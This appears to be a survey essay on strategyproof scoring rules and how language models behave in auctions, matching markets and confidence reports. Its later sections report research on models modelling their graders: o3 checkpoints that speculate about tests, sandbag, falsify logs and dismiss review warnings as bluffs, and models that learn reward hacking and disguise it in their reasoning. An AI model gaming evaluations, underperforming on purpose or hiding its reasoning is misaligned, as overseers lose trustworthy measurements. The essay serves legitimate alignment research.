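| Full procedure, explained through a menu | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategyproofness | 62% | 53% |
| Menu property alone | 71% | 59% |

Under the menu property, the other participants' rankings determine the set of prizes you could get, and your own ranking has no effect on that set. You then receive whichever prize in the set you ranked highest. This makes it easy to see that an honest ranking is safe, because your ranking is used only to choose among the prizes available to you.

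Players trained on the usual explanation learned the procedure well enough that 76% could work out the result of an example without a mistake on their first attempt, but they scored about the same on the questions as people who had learned almost nothing. The longer menu description included the full calculation of the set, and players seem to have missed the point among the details.

Better understanding changed behaviour less than one might hope. Players who scored below about 75% on the questions ranked honestly only about half the time, whatever their exact score. Most who scored higher ranked honestly in 80–100% of rounds. People seem either to grasp the idea and act on it or to miss it, and many missed it even with the best description.

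A designer could describe other strategyproof rules in the same way. For example, when a grader applies a hidden threshold to a model's stated confidence, the designer might tell the model, "We set the penalty for a wrong answer without looking at your confidence. We then count your answer or treat it as an abstention, whichever is better for you at the confidence you stated."

### What each approach asks the agent to trust

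A designer can show the agent the full rule, state only the guarantee that truth-telling is safe, or change the sequence of choices. The agent must take something different on trust in each case.

If the agent sees the full rule, it can check that honesty is best, but it still has to trust the designer to follow the rule and use genuine inputs. A bidder in a sealed second-price auction, for example, can't rule out the fake bids that worried Vickrey. Akbarpour and Li (2017), in *Credible Auctions*, consider an auctioneer who will break the rules whenever it is profitable and no single bidder would notice. Among the revenue-maximising auctions they study, the ascending auction is the only strategyproof one that such an auctioneer would run honestly.

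An agent that sees only the guarantee must trust that the designer will follow the rule and is right that honesty is in the agent's interest. As an example of why participants might be sceptical, Li notes that Google's advertising materials appeared to imply that its ad auction was strategyproof when it wasn't. But when Danz and colleagues gave 60 students only the guarantee and offered them the details of the payment rule on request, just one asked. The researchers are still uneasy about recommending that designers hide the incentives, since the incentives are supposed to make people honest.

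Changing the sequence of choices requires the least trust. Li proves that a rule is obviously strategyproof exactly when a designer can run it using only promises whose breach the affected agent would detect. A bidder in a clock auction needs to believe that she can quit for free and that, if she wins, she will pay the price shown. She would notice if either promise were broken. If some of her rivals are fake, she may pay more or miss the item, but quitting when the price reaches 30 is still her best plan.

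For a designer who can't change the sequence, the experiments favour stating the guarantee with a short reason and making the full rule available to anyone who wants to check it. Adding a brief description of the payment rule did little harm in Danz and colleagues' experiment. The largest increase in false reports came from showing people the payoffs of every possible report as they decided.

### Rules with no obvious version

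For some strategyproof rules, no sequence of questions makes honesty obvious. Li proves this for *top trading cycles*, in which people who each own one item trade in loops so that everyone in a loop gets the item they want most. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each like their own item least. Ann prefers Ben's item to Cal's, and she is the first to be asked which she prefers. If she names Ben's, Ben and Cal may want each other's items, which leaves her with her own. If she names Cal's, Cal may want hers, and she gets Cal's. The worst result of honesty is therefore worse for her than the best result of lying. The same problem arises if Ben or Cal goes first.

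Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed in 2018 that deferred acceptance has no obviously strategyproof version that works for every set of school priorities. Zhu, Shah and Parkes, who tried both kinds of format on language models in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), note that such a version exists for some priorities, for instance when there are four students and four schools with one place each, and every school ranks the same two students above the other two.

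A mechanism can make it obvious that truthful forecasting is safe if the agent treats a chance of winning as a result in itself, which Li's definition allows. Suppose the designer seals a random number between 0 and 100 in an envelope and runs a clock down from 100. If the clock reaches the sealed number while the agent is still in, the agent gets that percentage chance of winning a prize. If the agent quits first, it wins the prize if the event happens. An agent that gives the event a 70% chance should quit at 70, because quitting at any point gives it a 70% chance of winning. While the clock is above 70, staying in and quitting at 70 can't give it a lower chance, and once the clock is below 70, staying in can't give it a higher one.

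The drawback is that the designer gets less information. The agent reveals its exact belief only if the clock gets down to 70 before reaching the sealed number. In the other 30% of cases, the designer learns only that the belief is lower than the sealed number.

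## How language models behave when truth-telling is already optimal

Researchers have run many of these auctions and matching games with language models in place of people. The experiments provide evidence on whether a model reports truthfully when it can't gain by misreporting. They provide far less evidence on whether it then stops reasoning about the other participants, because most of them recorded only what the models reported.

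In all of these experiments, the prompt stated the rules, and the model was mainly uncertain about what its rivals would do. A model in training usually has to guess the rules too. If a model can't see that honesty is safe when the prompt states the rules, it is unlikely to see this when it has to infer them. But a model that ignores its rivals when it knows the rules might still try to guess how a hidden grader will score it.

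### Sealed bids and clocks

Zhu and colleagues ran second-price and clock auctions with four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They chose these older models because more capable ones make too few mistakes for a change of format to help. Three bidders competed for an item, each with a private value drawn at random between $0 and $49. In the second-price auction, each bidder submitted a sealed bid. In the clock auction, the price rose in 50-cent steps, and each bidder chose at every step whether to stay in, without seeing when its rivals quit. The table shows the average difference between bid and value.

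| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too little on average, whereas the students Kagel and Levin studied mostly bid too much. The clock auction brought every model closer to honest bidding and helped the two worst bidders most. These averages can hide errors because overbids and underbids cancel. Claude's sealed bids, for example, were only $0.50 below value on average but typically missed it by about $2. The clock seems to have reduced this scatter too. Losing bidders quit within $0.33 to $1.16 of their value on average, depending on the model. When the winners would have quit is unknown because the auction ends when the last rival leaves.

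In Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's experiments with people, watching the price clock helped much more than bidding live. Zhu and colleagues didn't separate the two, so their results don't show that models benefit from obvious strategyproofness in the formal sense.

A large bidding error can cost very little. A bidder with a value of $30 who bids $27 against two honest rivals loses an average of about 10 cents from an expected profit of about $3.75. These models bid in single auctions and had no chance to learn from the results, but a model that could learn from them would get only a faint signal that it was bidding too low.

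### Why the models bid too low

Before each decision, the models wrote a plan, which Zhu and colleagues asked them to keep to 50 words. The researchers collected 21,990 plans and searched them with a fixed list of keyword patterns, for example to find plans in which a model speculated about other bidders. When a plan included an amount, the bid almost always matched it closely. The plans are therefore a good guide to what a model was about to do, though they may leave out much of what led to the decision.

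The most common plan in the sealed auction was to bid just below value, to leave some profit after winning. That makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o planned to underbid in 66% of its first-price plans, 68% of its second-price plans and 60% of its third-price plans, and it bid between 82% and 88% of its value under all three rules. It seems to have applied a familiar strategy without checking whether it suited the payment rule.

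A model can misreport its value without thinking about its rivals. In the standard sealed auction, Gemini proposed bidding below its value in 88% of its plans but speculated about other bidders in only 5%. Gemma speculated about them in 73% of its plans and made the largest errors. A model can also forecast its rivals' bids and still bid its value, so whether it reports honestly is not good evidence of whether it is studying its rivals.

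### Explaining that honesty is safe

Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed format and added a short explanation to the rules, instructing the model to think of its bid as a maximum price because the bid determines whether it wins and the other bids determine what it pays. The average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95, with improvements in all four models. Another version, which described what happens if the bidder wins and if it loses, reduced the distance to $1.29. Both effects are statistically significant when tested alone, but narrowly miss the 5% threshold after a correction for having tested 20 prompts (the adjusted figure is 6.8%).

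None of the 600 plans written after the first explanation repeated its reason, and only roughly 3% described the payment rule correctly, about the same as before. The models may have used the explanation without writing it down, or the phrase "maximum price" may have led them to bid their full value without understanding why that was safe. A false explanation could help distinguish these possibilities, because a model that understood the rule would reject it. Zhu and colleagues have tried false explanations on newer models but haven't published the results.

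They also don't report whether the explanation reduced speculation about rivals. Their measures for this prompt cover the plans' statements about the rule. So the most direct evidence that an explanation makes models more honest doesn't show whether it also makes them reason less about others.

Zhu and colleagues also tested prompts with added instructions to think about other bidders. In the comparison group, 27.8% of plans speculated about other bidders, even though nothing a bidder could learn about its rivals would improve on an honest bid. The table shows the results with the added instructions.

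| Added instruction | Plans that speculate about rivals | Average distance from value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | $3.16 |
| Consider what the other bidders will do | 42.7% | $3.93 |
| Consider what they think you will do | 51.3% | $3.87 |
| All bidders are rational, and all know this. Is there a strategy they would all converge on? | 11.8% | $2.13 |

The first instruction made all four models less accurate, and the effect remained significant after the correction. The second instruction's effect on bids did not remain significant. Some of the extra speculation probably just repeated words from the prompt. Both instructions also prompted the models to consider whether these beliefs should change what the bidder does, which suggests that they should. The results show that inviting a model to think strategically can make it less honest under a strategyproof rule, but not that the models'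 unprompted speculation did any harm.

The last instruction improved the bids, although it was also about rivals. It pointed the models towards a strategy that would suit everyone, so they may not have needed to forecast anyone's bid. It is the only prompt in the study after which the models' bids improved and their plans also appeared to mention rivals less, though the decrease in mentions was not statistically significant.

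A model's written plans can also change with little change in its bids, so a developer who judged a prompt only by the plans could overestimate how much it helped. When Zhu and colleagues told the models to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that did so rose from 2% to 43%, but the average error fell only from $3.24 to $3.07.

The clock auction changed the models' plans more than any explanation did. In the sealed auction, the models gave various reasons for their bids, including fear of overpaying and guesses about rivals, while nearly all the plans in the clock auction relied mainly on comparing the current price with the bidder's value. Gemini, with a value of $34, wrote that it would leave if the price reached $33.50. A plan classified this way might still mention rivals in passing, and the format gave the models little to write about besides staying or leaving.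 Still, the result suggests that a designer may be able to make rivals less relevant to a model by changing the question it has to answer.

The models followed this rule even when they didn't state it. Claude's exits were $0.27 from its value when its plan spelled out the rule and $0.43 when it didn't, and both gaps are smaller than one step of the clock.

### More capable models and a misread rule

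Zhu and colleagues also tested four newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. When these models were given the usual description of the sealed second-price auction, their bids differed from their values by only $0.03 on average, leaving almost no room for an explanation to improve them. A second language model also checked a sample of the plans for an explanation of why honest bidding is safe. It found one in 45% of the plans from the newer models, compared with 2.7% of those from the older ones.

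Such an explanation may still refer to rivals. To prove that an honest bid is best, a bidder has to consider both the case where the highest rival bid is above the bidder's own value and the case where it is below. This differs from forecasting the rival's bid, and the bidder needs to do it only once for a given rule. A search of the plans for mentions of other bidders would count both kinds of reasoning. The keyword list caused a similar error with GPT-5, where 198 plans that explained why underbidding is a mistake were recorded as plans to underbid. All 198 led to bids within 50 cents of value.

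For some of the newer models, honest bidding depended on recognising the auction. One version of the prompt described the same rule using a "price to win", equal to the highest rival bid. A bidder that bids more than this price wins and pays it. Zhu and colleagues based this wording on Gonczarowski and colleagues' idea of describing a rule through a menu. Under this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by $8.70 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

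In 145 of its plans, most of them under this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned about the wrong auction rule. It correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction, which by Vickrey's formula is two-thirds of one's value when there are three bidders. The same model had bid perfectly under another description of the right rule. Designers therefore need to test their exact wording on the model they plan to use.

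Models can differ just as sharply when the wording is the same. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports a sealed second-price auction with three bidders. In each of 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its exact value of 90. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winner did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These are small samples from two models, and the researchers had to rerun one of the tests because of an error in reading the bids.

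In all 60 trials, the item went to the bidder who valued it most, so someone who checked only who won would have seen no difference between the two models. The smaller model probably lost nothing by bidding inaccurately, because it won anyway and its own bid didn't set the price. Under a strategyproof rule, a model can therefore misreport repeatedly without a loss that would reveal the error.

### Matching students with schools

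In Zhu and colleagues' matching experiment, each of four students ranked four schools under deferred acceptance. The prompt gave the student's true preference order, so an honest model only had to copy it. The prompt also included information about which schools most applicants seemed to favour, which is useless to a student under this rule. On average, the four older models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order, with rates ranging from 1% for GPT-4o to 8% for Gemini.

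Reminding the models that a rejection only moves an applicant on to the next choice reduced errors to 0.2%. Instructions to think harder increased them. When the researchers asked the models to consider where they would apply after a first rejection, errors rose to 7.8%, mostly because of GPT-4o and Gemma. When they asked what other students might expect the model to do, errors rose to 9.1%, and Gemma's rose from 2.6% to 14.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra thinking leads models to second-guess their true preferences when they don't fully understand that honesty is safe.

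The researchers also chose school priorities for which an obviously strategyproof version exists. In that version, the system offers students one school at a time and asks whether it is their favourite of those left. There were no errors on the first accuracy measure, which compared pairs of schools as before. But a student who accepts the first offer never ranks two schools, so there is no pair to check. When Zhu and colleagues checked each decision instead, they found that Claude made 16 errors in 194 decisions, Gemma made 3 in 210, and GPT-4o and Gemini made none. Claude's usual mistake was to turn down its favourite school. These rates can't be compared directly with errors in full rankings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the simpler questions helped.

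Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave models more opportunity to strategise. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places, and told every applicant the preferences and priorities of everyone else. This information is useful only if misreporting can win an applicant a better place, which is impossible under a strategyproof rule.

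For two of the rules, the researchers copied the instructions and preferences from an earlier experiment with people. These rules were deferred acceptance and a variant, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which gets some applicants better places by setting aside priorities that block others without helping their holders. Misreporting preferences can sometimes benefit an applicant under the variant. The researchers also tested serial dictatorship, which goes through applicants in random order and gives each one the remaining place they ranked highest.

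| Rule | Can misreporting pay? | Honest rankings, models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted variant | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |
| Serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The models were more honest than people under all three rules, although the figures for serial dictatorship come from studies with different instructions. The models also responded more closely to the incentives. Only the variant of deferred acceptance can reward misreporting, and the models were less honest under it than under ordinary deferred acceptance, while people were more honest.

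A model that just copied the ranking in its prompt would look honest under any rule, so the results for Boston's old system are an important check. Both models misreported far more often there, and when they did, they often got a place they preferred to the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. The models used what they knew about others when it could help them and mostly submitted honest rankings when it couldn't, so they weren't simply reluctant to change the ranking. These results cover only the rankings the models submitted, because Hoshino and colleagues didn't measure how often the models thought about other applicants before ranking honestly.

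Honesty varied across strategyproof rules. Under top trading cycles, where applicants in effect trade their priorities in loops, Gemini typically ranked honestly in only 70–90% of cases, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted variant, where misreporting can benefit an applicant. Models may find the trading procedure hard to follow, as people might, and Li's proof that it has no obviously strategyproof version gives one reason to expect difficulty. GPT-5.2 was also less honest under several rules when the prompt described companies and job seekers instead of schools and students or parents, although the incentives were the same.

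The models sometimes named the mechanism and mentioned its dominant strategy, although the prompts did neither. They had probably learned this from published work in economics. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish explanations of their mechanisms so that future models will learn them too. But if models are honest partly because they recognise a famous mechanism, their behaviour is weaker evidence of what they would do under a newly invented scoring scheme. Models can also make mistakes by recalling the wrong result, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with the "price to win".

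### Confidence reports that decide selection

Zhou and colleagues, who designed schemes that remove the gain from exaggerating when agents compete for places, ran the experiment closest to AI grading. Six agents (two each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) offered material in response to 200 web searches, and the system selected the two with the highest stated confidence. Each agent first stated its confidence without any incentive. The researchers then held its contribution fixed and asked for its confidence again, under payoffs described in the prompt.

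In some conditions, the agent could also use a tool that calculated the agent's expected payoff for each allowed report. The tool didn't indicate which report was best, and the agent made the final choice. The table shows how far reports moved from the agents' initial confidence, and how many agents that would have missed selection raised their confidence enough to cross the cutoff.

| Payoff | Tool | Average change in confidence, up or down | Crossed the cutoff |
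|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Benefit plus Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Benefit plus Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Brier score, with the benefit subtracted | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| The same, plus the pivot charge and credit for usefulness | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Even without an incentive, the agents often gave a different number when asked twice, so their initial confidence is only a rough measure of what they believed. But none of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff in that condition. When selection brought a benefit, their average confidence was 0.218 higher than without an incentive, and almost all of them crossed. Adding the Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but about half still crossed.

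Honesty was not the best strategy in that condition. Selection was worth one point, and exaggerating could lower the expected Brier score by at most one point, so in practice agents gained by exaggerating whenever it won them a place. The agents that stayed below the cutoff probably could have scored higher by exaggerating. With the tool, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, which suggests that some had been more honest without it only because they hadn't worked out the payoffs. But agents with the tool also saw their rivals' reports, which may explain some of the difference.

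Agents with the same kind of tool were almost completely honest under the two schemes that subtract the benefit. They chose a report with the highest payoff in 93.7% of cases under the simpler scheme and 86.7% under the one with the charge and credit, compared with 78.3% when exaggerating raised their payoff. In each condition, they mostly picked the best entry in a table, and the scoring determined whether that entry was honest.

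A strategyproof scheme is supposed to make it unnecessary to calculate payoffs from rivals' reports. Here, the tool did that calculation afresh for each decision. The agents didn't have to reason about their rivals, but only because the tool had already taken them into account. The experiment shows that models will choose honesty when a trusted calculation shows that it is in their interest, but not that they recognise the scheme's guarantee or stop considering what their rivals do.

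Zhou and colleagues never ran the two compensated schemes without the tool, so nobody knows whether a model that had only read the rule would have reported honestly. They also didn't try the simplest alternative, telling the model that honesty is its best strategy and leaving out the payoffs. Danz and colleagues got fewer false reports from people that way than by showing them the payoffs in full.

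The dependence on a tool would also matter in practice, because a deployed agent may have to estimate its payoffs itself. Zhou and colleagues simulated this by replacing the models with a program that chose the report with the highest estimated payoff, then adding small random errors to its estimates. With typical errors of 0.05 points, the program's reports changed who was selected, or in what order, in 18.6% of cases under the simpler scheme and 11.2% under the scheme with the charge and credit. An agent that understood the guarantee would avoid these mistakes by reporting its belief without estimating payoffs.

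## Why training can teach evaluator-modelling anyway

A scoring scheme determines what a model can gain in one kind of task. But developers train a model on many kinds of task, with many graders, and habits it learns in one can appear in another. So a model can still study the grader in a particular task even when the developer has made sure it gains nothing there by doing so.

### How a useless habit survives

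Suppose a model speculates about its grader with probability *q* before it answers. Its average reward is *R*₁ when it speculates and *R*₀ when it doesn't. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the push that training gives the habit is proportional to

*q*(1 − *q*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀).

If speculating neither helps nor hurts, *R*₁ equals *R*₀ and the push is zero. Training on that task will neither strengthen nor weaken the habit, so a model that already speculates half the time will probably keep doing so.

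Suppose speculation about scoring raises the average reward by 0.1 in a tenth of the training tasks and lowers it by *c* in the rest, perhaps by using up space the model needs for its work. If a single habit governs all the tasks, the average effect of training on it is proportional to 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9*c*. This is positive whenever *c* is below about 0.011, so the habit grows in all the tasks, even those where it slightly lowers the reward. A model that can tell the two kinds of task apart may learn to speculate only where it helps, but only if *c* is above zero. To weaken the habit, a developer has to reduce the gain in the tasks where speculation still raises the reward, or make it lower the reward elsewhere. Penalising every word of reasoning would do the latter, but it would also discourage useful reasoning.

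Training can also reinforce speculation by accident. The algorithm often gives one score to a whole response and then makes everything in it more or less likely, including passages that contributed nothing. If two of a model's four attempts at a problem succeed, and both happen to mention hidden tests, the update makes the model more likely to mention them again. Such coincidences roughly cancel out over many updates, so they are a poor explanation for a large, steady rise in such mentions.

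A better explanation may be that thinking about the grader often improves the work. A programmer who asks what hidden tests might check will think of empty inputs and other unusual cases, and write better code. Even a faultless grader would give that code a higher score. This could be why metagaming rose in OpenAI's training while successful reward hacking stayed very low.

Researchers have mostly argued about these pressures without measuring them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer who knew which pressure was responsible could change that part of training.

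Habits learned on some tasks can carry over to others that differ in important ways. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm. Its rate of successful hacking then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking meant causing serious harm. When they trained it only on tasks without oversight, the rate of successful hacks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the habit carry over.

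That experiment used example answers instead of rewards, and reinforcement learning may not be the main source of every unwanted habit. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from the combination of its initial training on text and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The researchers hadn't expected this, and they don't claim it holds for other models. A developer who finds evaluator-modelling in a finished model should test copies from earlier stages before concluding that the reward caused it.

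### Metagaming in the training of o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya made that kind of comparison for OpenAI's o3. They examined checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before it had any safety training. They used another model to flag metagaming in the chains of thought, meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario.

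During this stretch, the model became more likely to write that it was in an alignment test, meaning one that checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. The rate on such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't been training it on them. The rate stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks, but the broader category of metagaming rose on both. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report increases in more recent training runs.

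They then looked closely at five tests.

- In the survey test, the model answers questions privately to gain new powers in a later deployment. It must then give a copy of its answers to a safety board that will refuse the upgrade if they seem too power-seeking.
- In the sandbagging test, the model learns that doing well on a set of questions will have an unwelcome consequence, such as blocking its deployment.
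- The coding test is the impossible software task during which the model wondered about hidden tests.
- In the log test, it has readings above a required limit and may falsify them to avoid a penalty. Its instructions push it strongly towards a goal.
- In the last test, it plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it may deceive the other player to raise its score.

In the log test, a growing share of responses contained metagaming while the amount of reasoning per response stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also acted on its guesses, for instance by searching its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. It increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be judging it. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice these terms, so a keyword list written in advance would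 probably have missed them.

More metagaming didn't always mean worse behaviour. In the survey test, the model considered more and more theories about what would earn a reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

The most useful result for a designer comes from two versions of the sandbagging test. The prompt said that deployment would be blocked by a score above a certain threshold in the first version, and by a score below it in the second. Awareness of the evaluation, under many different definitions, rose significantly during training only in the first version. There, a model that pursues both a high score and deployment has to work out which matters more and what the evaluator really wants. In the second version, answering well serves both aims, so information about the evaluator has almost no value.

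This suggests that removing a conflict of incentives can stop a trained model from dwelling on its evaluator, at least in writing. But this is only one test, and the version with the conflict also gave the model more to write about.

OpenAI then gave o3 its safety training. The table compares the late checkpoint with the deployed model on the three tests for which Schoen and Nitishinskaya give figures.

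| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in the sandbagging test and fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in the log test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model can pass safety training by predicting what the training rewards, without adopting the intended reasons for behaving well. If its prediction is wrong, it may be easier for the model to revise the prediction than to stop predicting.

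The fall in the log test may mean that the model learned to act well for the intended reasons, or only that it learned not to write its metagaming down. The researchers say they can't yet tell which.

Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. In online discussion of the study, Schoen reported seeing almost none on very simple coding problems or in single chat questions about AI research. As a rule of thumb, Schoen expects metagaming where it would have helped a model trained only on scored tasks.

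Schoen also described a simpler test, in which a direct instruction conflicted with a hint about what would earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the deployed model did. It even decoded a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. When warned that people would review any response that followed the hint, the model sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff. Such a model might also disbelieve a developer who tells it that honest answers are safe.

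### What critics see in the same transcripts

Critics accept that the model wrote these things but disagree about what the transcripts show. One critic objects that a prompt rarely makes clear what lies outside its scenario. Suppose someone writes a prompt requesting a program and doesn't mention grading. That person might want the model to think only about the program, or might expect it to consider how someone would judge the result. To decide which, the model has to reason about the prompt's author, who is also outside the scenario. On this view, a model has to do some metagaming even to try to avoid it.

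The critic's main example is a transcript in which the late checkpoint had to say whether a quoted text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model reasoned at length about who had written the question and tried to recall the dataset it came from. The critic found the question just as unclear, and worked out the expected answer by looking up the paper that introduced the dataset. The critic argues that an intelligent reader faced with an ambiguous question will naturally ask what its author meant.

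Schoen replied that the study included this transcript to show how hard some of the reasoning is to interpret, not as a typical example. Other examples are clearer, such as a model considering whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. Schoen agreed that the field needs better definitions, and pointed out that, according to the study, metagaming does no harm in itself.

The objection applies strongly to the definition but much less to the finding that this reasoning increased. The tests stayed the same between checkpoints, so ambiguous prompts alone can't explain the increase, although training may have made the model more inclined to puzzle over them.

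Another critic argues that o3 fails the sandbagging test because it misunderstands what the user wants, rather than because it wants to be deployed. The critic changed the test materials in two ways to make the user's intention clearer, without telling the model not to underperform. Sandbagging disappeared both times, though the critic admits that the model may have read one change as an instruction not to sandbag. A reply compares such changes to fixing one loophole in a coding task, which leaves the tendency to look for loopholes in place. On either account, the model's behaviour depended on a guess about what somebody wanted, and clearer instructions made that guess less harmful.

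The first critic also distinguishes fixed habits from flexible pursuit of reward. A model with a fixed habit repeats something that used to score well, such as a flattering phrase, even when it no longer helps. A model that pursues reward flexibly changes its behaviour as it learns more about the grader. The critic thinks everyday misbehaviour is mostly fixed habit, and that flexible pursuit appears mainly when a task looks like a scored exercise.

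If the scoring scheme improves, a model that responds to its grader may behave honestly as soon as it recognises that honesty scores better, whereas a fixed habit may persist until further training removes it. *Why do models task game* finds evidence of flexible pursuit in DeepSeek v4 Pro. Whether that model gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success could earn points. A developer may have to deal with both kinds of gaming in the same model.

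### Four ways to train against it

The main remedies differ in whether they remove the gain from exploiting the grader or leave it in place and change something else.

| Remedy | Does exploiting the grader still pay in training? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the grader | Not through the faults that the developer repairs | The incentive |
| Permit the exploit in the training prompt | Yes | The circumstances in which the model expects to exploit a grader |
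| Teach reasons for behaving well | Yes, unless the developer also repairs the grader | The habits and rules the model brings to the task |
| Penalise mentions of the exploit | Yes, if the model doesn't mention it | What the model writes |

### Repairing the grader

Repairing the grader is the only one of these remedies that acts on the incentive directly. *IR³* (2026) proposes a method for cases where the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. It splits the estimated reward into a clean part and a part that rewards exploits. The developer can then train on the clean part alone, subtract the exploitative part as a penalty, or set a ceiling on it and raise the penalty whenever the model exceeds it. The method can also generate several answers and keep those that score well without relying on exploits. Each option depends on the split being right, because the model can still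 gain by finding any exploit misclassified as clean.

Telling the model not to exploit a faulty grader is much less effective. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training four models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The prompts described three ways to cheat and ranged from requesting it to forbidding it. Prohibitions delayed cheating and made it less common, but all four models still learned to cheat. When the prompts discouraged cheating, the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could still identify the methods as reward hacking, but described its own use of them as *preventing* reward hacking.

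Graders are worth repairing, but a model can still gain by predicting what an incomplete grader will check. It may also keep old habits that the repaired grader neither rewards nor punishes.

### Permitting the exploit during training

A developer who can't find every fault can try to limit the damage from the ones that remain. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported in 2025 that this damage can be serious. They taught a model about reward hacking and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including cooperating with malicious actors and attempting sabotage. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to wider misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

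The same researchers found that they could largely prevent the spread by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to hack, but it was no longer learning to break a rule. In one such prompt, from Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the developer tells the model that the training run is partly a search for faulty environments and asks it to hack whenever it can.

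The developer removes the permission after training, hoping the hacking will stop too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models had to write an arithmetic expression but could also tamper with the code that checked it. They exploited this loophole nearly 100% of the time with an added line in the training prompt that pointed to it, and almost never without that line.

Inoculation doesn't reduce the reward for exploiting the grader. The model still practises finding the grader's faults, and a later prompt that resembles the training prompt might bring the behaviour back. But the permission removes the need to work out whether the developer would object or how to avoid getting caught. Inoculation may therefore reduce some evaluator-modelling during training without reducing the model's attention to what the grader checks.

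The permission may also have to be in the prompt. Jose and Stastny tried to use invented documents to teach a model beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable, but this didn't prevent emergent misalignment once the model had learned to hack.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) handles faulty graders differently, by labelling each training example with the strength of its evaluator. The model is meant to learn how its behaviour should change as evaluation improves, so that a developer can later request behaviour suited to a stronger evaluator than any used in training. The paper reports two deliberately small experiments as initial evidence. Even if the method works at scale, it makes the model's behaviour depend on what it is told about its evaluator. That may produce better work, but it would also train the model to consider its evaluator, so it would not suit a developer who wants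 the model to stop doing this.

### Teaching reasons that don't depend on being watched

A model has less need to predict who is checking if it behaves well because it understands that as its role. In its constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic asks them to act consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing them. If a model has really adopted this rule, it has one less reason to look for signs of a test.

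Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) tested whether such rules survive when later training rewards breaking them. They wrote three short constitutions for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. All three contained the same five rules, including never to game an evaluation and to be honest. The honesty rule required the model to behave the same whether or not it believed someone was observing it. One constitution gave no reasons for the rules. Another required the model to follow them because the constitution assigned them. The third based four of the rules on the fifth, loyalty to America, for instance on the grounds that the world would stop trusting American AI if it gamed evaluations.

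The researchers taught the rules through invented documents, example answers and rewards from a judge. Before any further training, the models gamed their scores less than the original model did on short tasks that included an explicit flawed marking scheme, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". On software tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, they cheated about as often as the original model.

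The researchers then trained the original model and two of the constitution-trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible coding problems, and the other two models also learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of the training to questions that rewarded following the constitution did not change this. But the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original on the short tasks, which were unlike the ones that had rewarded cheating.

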